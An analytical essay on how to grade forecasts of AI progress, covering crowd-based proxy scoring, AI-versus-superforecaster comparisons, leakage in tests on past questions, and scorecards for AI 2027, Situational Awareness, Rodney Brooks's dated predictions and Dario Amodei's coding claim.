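Scoring forecasts against a crowd forecast instead of the outcome can reduce the effect of luck. Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%, and one person says 70% while another says 60%. If they are scored against the outcome, the better forecaster loses whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 30% of the time. The better forecaster would win every time if the two were scored against a crowd forecast of 70%. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* uses simulations to identify conditions under which scoring against crowd forecasts is more reliable than scoring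 against outcomes.

Proxy scores can mislead when the crowd is wrong. If the crowd's forecast in this example is 60%, the worse forecaster gets the better proxy score every time, and adding more questions on which the crowd makes the same mistake won't help. Proxy scores are useful for finding promising forecasters quickly, but they are unfair to someone whose main strength is seeing what the crowd misses, because only the outcomes can show that strength.

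Atanasov, the economist Ezra Karger and Tetlock studied the same delay in a 2025 *Management Science* paper, listed in Tetlock's *Vita*. The title, *Full Accuracy Scoring Accelerates the Discovery of Skilled Forecasters*, states the main finding.

Another approach is to test people directly. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy. That makes the test a good way to decide whom to recruit, but the unexplained 25% means it can't replace a track record.

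### Two tests of AI forecasters in 2026

Two organisations compared AI systems with skilled humans in 2026, and their results seem to conflict. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. In Metaculus's January-to-April tournament, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots.

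Metaculus's comparison is simpler. A team of bots and a team of professionals answered the same 99 questions, and the bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus had chosen the bot team by its results on other questions, so lucky answers on these 99 couldn't help a bot qualify. The professionals led by an average of 1.25 points per question on a logarithmic scale, which is about the difference between giving 70% and giving 69% to the outcome that occurred.

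Such a small lead could easily be luck. The 95% interval ran from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the bots. With scores that variable, a judge would need about 1,650 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 1.25 points. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points, and about 35 questions would have been enough to detect that lead.

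In the comparison of individuals, by contrast, nine of the ten professionals scored higher than every bot. Metaculus considers the team result more rigorous, because ranking many individuals makes it more likely that someone is misplaced by luck.

ForecastBench compares people and AI systems that answered different questions. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and the AI systems have answered newer questions since. Half the questions in each round come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and half from data series such as share prices. To adjust for difficulty on the market questions, ForecastBench subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. If the market price is 90% and the event doesn't happen, the market's squared error is 0.81. A forecaster who said 85% has a squared error of 0.72, and gets credit for doing 0.09 better.

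Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, recalculated these scores. On the 57 market questions that had resolved, the superforecasters beat the market by an average of 0.017. The leading AI system, from the company Cassi, beat it by 0.022 on its own questions. The ranges of uncertainty overlap almost completely, so the data are consistent with parity or with a modest advantage for either side. Finding no difference is good evidence of equality only when the record is long enough to reveal a difference.

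Of the 527 entries Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The comparison is slightly unfair to the participants, who saw a market price that was ten days older. Dominus also found that the average entry did better relative to the market on questions that were hard for the market, so the adjustment doesn't remove every effect of difficulty. He estimates that this made almost no difference to the superforecasters' score.

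Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in the 2024 round worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. The objection is sound, though Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the result. ForecastBench tested whether AI matched those individual forecasts, and Metaculus tested whether a team of bots matched a current team of professionals. Neither test found a clear difference, so the two results are compatible.

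The bots have continued to do well since the spring. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer cup, including first. De Neufville, who works with one of the competing companies, had thought a year earlier that AI couldn't match the best human forecasters. He still considers such standings closer to exhibition results than to a strict test.

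### Leakage in tests on past questions

Hundreds of questions can take a long time to resolve, so researchers often test AI systems on questions whose answers are already known. This provides a large sample immediately, but the test is valid only if the system has no access to the answers. When information about the answers reaches the system, it is called leakage, and a larger sample doesn't correct for it.

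The choice of questions can give the answers away, as with those that could only have resolved early. Paleka and colleagues found that search can give them away too. Researchers usually let a system search only for pages published before a certain date, but websites update old pages without changing the date, and search engines rank old pages using what people have learned since. A search for "wuhan" limited to the period before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

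The answer may also have been in a model's training data. Developers publish cutoff dates for this data, but the dates are unreliable. One version of GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023 and responded that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date and place. They acknowledge that it might have guessed, since newspaper articles from October had discussed a possible visit.

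For reasons like these, *AI forecasting in 2026* doesn't accept tests on past questions as conclusive evidence that AI matches superforecasters. Epoch AI notes that ForecastBench avoids the problem by asking only about events that haven't happened yet. Metaculus's tournament did the same.

A system can still copy human forecasts of future events. ForecastBench gives participants a recent market price for each market question, and the superforecasters also had this price. The institute's test models scored about 16 points higher on its 100-point index when they were given the price, but they would have scored even higher by submitting the price unchanged.

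## What do graded forecasts of AI progress show?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI might develop from unreliable assistants in mid-2025 to superhuman systems by the end of 2027. It gives figures for benchmark scores, revenue and computing power, so anyone can compare them with what actually happened. But yes/no grades wouldn't show how early or late each figure was reached.

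*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), by some of the same authors, therefore uses a pace multiplier, which is the actual speed of progress divided by the speed the scenario predicted. A multiplier of 1 means progress is on pace, and 0.5 means it is half as fast as predicted.

One of the items is the value of the leading AI company. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario appeared in early April 2025. In the scenario, a company reaches $500 billion in June, about two and a half months later. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months. The predicted time divided by the actual time is 2.5/6, or about 0.42, compared with the project's figure of 0.44.

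When progress falls short of the predicted level, the calculation needs an assumption about how the predicted score rises over time. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. If the predicted score rises in a straight line, it passes 74.5% after 19% of the predicted period, so the multiplier is 0.19.

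A straight line suits revenue less well, because revenue tends to grow by a percentage rather than a fixed amount. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, compared with a predicted $18 billion. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives $5.5 billion for the end of 2024. From that starting point, the multiplier is 1.16 with a straight line and 1.09 with steady percentage growth.

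### From fifteen predictions to one number

The project's headline figure was about 65%, although its fifteen numerical predictions had an average multiplier of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the fifteen were about computing power, which grew mostly as predicted. To stop one subject from dominating, the project combined the predictions within each category before combining the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%.

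If the seven computing predictions averaged 95%, for example, the other eight must have averaged about 58% for the overall average to be 75%. Giving the computing predictions less weight is reasonable, because the authors were more uncertain about what AI could do with a given amount of computing power than about the amount itself. But the choice of weights changes the result by 10 to 19 percentage points, which is more than most events in 2025 could have changed it.

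In the scenario, AI takes over its own development during 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. Dividing by the multiplier of 0.65 changes this to between 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The project expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so it moved the estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### The August regrade and the November surprise

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) put progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace and used 75% to calculate new dates. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier 65%, because the update dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 computing predictions, and split one estimate into two.

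Dropping old items can change the result without any new progress. Removing an item at 19% from fifteen that average 75% raises the average to 79%, while removing computing items that were on pace lowers it. Old targets are weak evidence of current speed, so there is a case for leaving them out of a forecast, but they still belong in the authors' track record.

Three months later, new evidence reversed the verdict on one of the scenario's most important predictions, how much AI would speed up AI research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

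Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this would put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The scenario was then 19 months old, so this item would have made 24 months of predicted progress in 19 months, a multiplier of about 1.26. In February the project had judged the same item to be well behind the scenario.

Lifland and colleagues were surprised too. Even the most aggressive version of their model, less than three months old, had given a probability of under 4% to an acceleration this large by November. If a rival model had given it 30%, the estimate would be more than seven times as likely under the rival model as under theirs. All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

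The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the calculation. The evidence is strong enough to justify withdrawing the verdict that AI research is speeding up more slowly than the scenario predicted, but far too weak to support a figure as precise as "five months ahead".

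The financial items have also changed. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualized revenue and a $2.5 trillion valuation by the end of 2026. *Fortune* reported in December that OpenAI's revenue was about $50 billion, almost exactly on a path of steady growth from $18 billion to $55 billion. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November, according to the Associated Press. Assuming steady percentage growth, that gives a multiplier of about 0.9, twice the February figure for valuation.

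### What the multiplier leaves out

The main attraction of a pace multiplier is that it separates speed from direction. Someone who foresaw the right developments but expected them too soon gets a number below 1 instead of a list of failures. But the method assumes that events are following the scenario's path, and some errors have nothing to do with speed. For example, *AI 2027* put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the project later judged the real lead among American companies to be two months at most.

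The project graded such statements separately and found most of them on pace, but some were easy to get right. For example, it acknowledged that a long passage about how companies train models to follow written principles was already true when the scenario came out, which means the passage isn't evidence of foresight.

The grade also depends on the starting point used to measure progress. Suppose a scenario says that AI made research 1.2 times as fast at the start of a year and will make it 1.5 times as fast by the end. Later estimates put the true figures at 1.0 and 1.25. Measured from the original start, research gained 0.05 of the predicted 0.30, a multiplier of 0.17. Measured from the revised start, it gained 0.25, a multiplier of 0.83. These figures are invented, but something similar happened to *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project decided that AI had been helping researchers less in early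 2025 than it had thought, and said that its grade for this item was "arguably" too harsh. A low grade can fairly describe an error in the published level, but it misleads readers who take it as the speed of change.

Another item has two possible grades because of a mistake in a graph. METR measures how long a coding task can be, in human working time, before AI's success rate falls below 80%. Progress on this measure was 0.66 times as fast as the published curve, but 1.04 times as fast as a central curve from the forecasters' model. A judge grading the public record should use 0.66, since readers saw the published curve. The 1.04 figure is useful for deciding whether to trust the model.

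The multiplier is not a proper score. A forecaster who wants a figure above 1 only has to predict slow progress. One who aims for 1 gains nothing by admitting uncertainty, because the calculation uses a single path and ignores how confident the forecaster was in it. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel, since items at 0.5 and 1.5 average to a perfect 1. A deadline ladder for each milestone would avoid these problems, but the authors would have had to publish one in 2025.

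### Was the scenario a forecast?

Kokotajlo and colleagues called the AI 2027 scenario "our best guess" and said they aimed for predictive accuracy. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI, and that their medians were somewhat later. Given the later medians, critics can reasonably ask whether it would count against the forecasters if human-level AI did not arrive in 2027.

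A scenario can unfold faster than its writer expects events to, even if each step takes its most likely duration. Suppose a development needs ten steps in sequence, each with a 60% chance of taking one month and a 40% chance of taking four. A scenario that uses the most likely duration for each step takes ten months. The expected total is 22 months, and the chance that all ten steps take one month is 0.6%.

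Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, had a median of 2030 for an AI that could outperform the best human programmers, while the scenario had it in March 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would arrive around March 2028, so progress could be much slower than in the scenario and still be well ahead of Lifland's own forecast.

Readers can fairly grade the scenario's pace, because its authors published it as a guide to what would happen, but it would be unfair to treat 2027 as the date by which they thought success more likely than not. Likewise, if the scenario comes true, each author should get credit only for the probability they gave to 2027.

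### The 2025 AI Digest survey

The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most had worked in or studied the field, usually for five years or less. Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people. The table gives the median forecasts and the outcomes as Epoch AI reports them. The last column divides the actual gain by the predicted gain to show how fast progress was relative to the forecast, assuming linear progress.

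| Measure | Start | Forecast | Outcome | Actual ÷ predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.56 |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.04 |
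| Revenue of three AI companies | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 2.27 |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.11 |

The average of 1.15 across the five benchmarks makes the forecast look good despite large errors on Cybench and SWE-bench. The starting points are also uncertain. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best SWE-bench score from 55% to 71.7% around the time people were answering, and some of them started from the older score. Measured from 55%, the SWE-bench figure rises from 0.56 to 0.78.

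Epoch AI described the OSWorld forecast as fairly close, based on an outcome of 66.3%. A later correction to 72.6% raised the error from about 6 percentage points to about 13.

The forecast for revenue was worse. The survey's baseline was partly out of date, since the companies were really earning about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew nearly fivefold. Even tripling from the correct baseline would have given only $19.2 billion. If revenue grew at a steady rate, it passed $16 billion around the start of August 2025, about five months earlier than forecast. For someone deciding how many data centres to build, that is as much a timing error as a five-month delay.

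The Brier score can be used on the four questions that asked for probabilities. These were whether OpenAI would raise its official risk levels for cybersecurity, for weapons such as biological ones, for models acting on their own, and for persuasion. OpenAI dropped the persuasion category during the year, so nobody could resolve that question. The median forecasts for the other three were 60%, 30% and 65%, and all three events happened. The average Brier score is 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. A proper score can cover only these three questions in the survey, which are too few to show anything about skill.

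People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate. One participant wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that they had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. Critics more often accuse AI enthusiasts of exaggerating its practical value.

Later evidence points further in the same direction. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had also expected too little. Todd found that his own forecasts, published in March 2025, were too slow as well. Only AI company leaders had mostly been too optimistic. The progress they expected in six months tended to take between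 six and 18 months, a pace multiplier between 0.33 and 1.

### Two years after *Situational Awareness*

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that AI would be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and that the American government would take charge of the most advanced projects by 2027 or 2028. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of the essay's predictions, with three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to judge.

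One of the three on-track predictions is that more computing power and better methods would together multiply the effective computing behind AI about tenfold a year. An earlier audit by Nathan Delisle found that individual models were scattered by a factor of about three on either side of that trend. At tenfold growth a year, a factor of three is about six months of progress, so some models arrived that much earlier or later than the trend predicted.

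Aschenbrenner's prediction about investment is also rated on track, and the scorecard calls it his most clearly vindicated claim. He was right that spending would rise enormously, but it has risen faster than he projected. A judge who marks down forecasts when events happen later than predicted should also count this underestimate as a timing error.

Revenue appears to be a miss in the other direction. Aschenbrenner sketched about $100 billion a year by mid-2026, while Jamie Harris's evaluation in March put the most generous figure at $60 billion. At the 2025 growth rate, though, revenue would go from $60 billion to $100 billion in about four months, roughly the time that remained, so a 40% shortfall in a quantity growing this fast can be a very small error in timing.

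The claim graded wrong was that freely downloadable models would fade while American companies kept a lasting lead through secrecy. In mid-2026 the best downloadable models were three to six months behind. A commenter objected that they were still far from the frontier and that investors clearly believed in the companies' advantage. The scorecard's author replied that "fade" and "no lasting advantage" are different claims, and that only the first had clearly failed. That distinction is sound, and later evidence supports the verdict. In December 2026 Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, put the gap at about three months. The author had promised to reopen the question if the gap exceeded 18 months for two generations of models.

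A written condition like this is the scorecard's best feature because it limits how far the judge can move the standard later. The author also warns that concrete predictions are the easiest to grade, so the score is weaker evidence about the essay's strategic claims. For the prediction that AI will do a researcher's job, the scorecard found in mid-2026 that nobody had demonstrated AI doing research from start to finish without human help. METR's November estimate makes success by the end of 2027 more likely, but the prediction is still pending.

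### Rodney Brooks's dated predictions

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has worked in AI for 50 years, is a well-known sceptic about how fast new technology will arrive. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, each with a date, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he concluded that his predictions had held up well but that he had been "a little too optimistic" overall.

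Most of the predictions are that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. "No earlier than 2028" counts as correct whether the event comes in 2028, in 2060 or never, so anyone who expects delays can easily achieve a high success rate. The few predictions that also have a final date are more informative. Brooks predicted that space companies would be flying tourists to the edge of space more than once a week no earlier than 2022, but by 2026. He was right about 2022 but wrong about 2026, because one company was rebuilding its fleet and the other had paused its flights.

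In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, published in mid-2026, Brooks (2026) declared seven predictions settled before their dates. Some of these rulings were safe, such as the one on his prediction that electric cars would not reach 30% of American sales before 2027, because their share in 2025 was below 8.5%. Others depended on judgment, such as his view that driverless taxis could not spread from about ten American cities to fifty during 2027. The State of AI Report waits until its predictions' twelve months are over before grading them, and Brooks could have waited too with no disadvantage.

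To his credit, Brooks made the taxi prediction easier to disprove by counting services whose staff can intervene remotely, though he had originally meant cars with no human help. He doesn't apply this looser standard to another of his predictions, that no driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points will operate in a major American city before 2032, even in a limited area. Waymo, Google's driverless taxi company, arguably offers this already. If its service counts, Brooks's date was at least six years too late. He puts such cases in a category called "hemming and hawing", for achievements that look like what companies promised but rely on hidden human help. The distinction is real, but Brooks, like Kurzweil, is deciding how to interpret his own predictions.

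His best-known success has a similar problem. He predicted that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models, the technology behind chatbots, as fulfilling that prediction. He admits that he did not foresee that it would be language models and that he was lucky with the date. Language models are a form of deep learning, so a strict judge might say that nothing beyond deep learning has emerged yet.

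Brooks's record is more useful for comparing fields than for ranking him against *AI 2027*. He was usually too optimistic about robots and rockets, which have to work in crowded homes and on launch pads, while many forecasters of language models were too pessimistic in the same years. A single verdict on whether technology is ahead of schedule would hide this difference.

### Ninety per cent of the code

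In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that within three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months it might be writing essentially all the code. The first forecast has a clear deadline of September 2025, but Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant.

| Whose code | September 2025 | Late 2026 |
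|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own | Possibly close; Amodei said in October that it was true | AI writes most of the code at the leading companies |
| All new software | Far below 90% | Not established |

Amodei's claim is most naturally read broadly, because he was speaking to a general audience about programming and did not limit it to his company. Read that way, it was wrong at the deadline. Google, which had better access to AI than most employers, had said in April 2025 that well over 30% of its new code involved AI suggestions that programmers had accepted.

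On the narrow reading, the claim came true at most about a month late, if we accept Amodei's own report. An independent judge would want to know what he was counting. AI can write 90% of the lines a company adds while people still write the hardest parts, and the share also depends on whether the count includes throwaway scripts or code that programmers later rewrite. By late 2026 these details matter less at the leading companies, where the direction of his forecast has clearly proved right.

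If AI still doesn't write 90% of all new software in December 2026, the broad claim will have taken at least 21 months instead of six. Its pace multiplier would be below 0.29, a slower pace than Todd's rule of thumb for AI executives. The judge should record a miss for the claim as Amodei stated it, and a separate near miss for Anthropic's code. His second prediction, that AI "may" write essentially all code within a year, is too hedged to grade as right or wrong.
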